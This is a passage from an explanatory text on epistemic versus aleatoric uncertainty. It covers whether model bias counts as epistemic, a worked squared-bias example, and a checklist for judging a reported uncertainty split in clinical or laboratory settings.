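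Jiménez et al. and Wizgall et al. take the other side and count systematic error as epistemic, because a better model would remove it. Part of the dispute is about the word "uncertainty". A bias of known size isn't an uncertainty, since the analyst would subtract it. An analyst can be uncertain about the size of an unknown bias, but expressing that uncertainty requires a distribution over possible truths. Suppose the analyst fitting a straight line thinks the true mean is x + cx², where c has mean 0 and variance 1. The line's bias at x = 0 is 2c/3, so before seeing any data the analyst expects a squared bias of 4/9 = 0.444. This expected value is an uncertainty and doesn't depend on the true value of c, whereas the actual squared bias is an error that would be 0 if c were 0 and 4 if c were 3.

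On this reading, Alamri and colleagues are right that the actual bias can't be calculated from a model's output. But a physician who sees "epistemic uncertainty: 0.04" will assume it covers everything a better model could fix, and in that sense Jiménez and colleagues are right to call it incomplete. Posterior risk comes closest to what the physician wants, but it requires a prior that someone has to justify.

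### Questions to ask about a reported split

- **What differed between the models?** If only the seeds did, the epistemic figure leaves out the data variance. If the models are draws from a posterior, ask which prior and which approximation produced them.
- **Does the figure describe the model in use?** Disagreement among ten networks doesn't measure the error of their average.
- **Could the models all be wrong in the same way?** Fitting a different class of model to the same data is a cheap check. If its predictions differ from the ensemble's by far more than the ensemble's own spread, that spread is too small to cover the choice of model.
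- **What else supports the aleatoric figure?** Repeated outcomes at the same inputs are the best evidence.
- **Does the total match the errors on new cases?** If reported totals average 1.34 and squared errors average 2, then 0.66 is missing. A match supports only the total, since a noise variance of 1 and a squared bias of 0.34 would produce the same 1.34.
- **Did anyone check sizes, or only rankings?** Rankings are enough for choosing which cases to refer to a specialist, but an interval or a comparison with the cost of an error needs sizes.
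- **What will someone do with the figure?** A clinic deciding which patients to refer may need the total, while a laboratory deciding which measurement to make next needs to know how much each one would improve the model.
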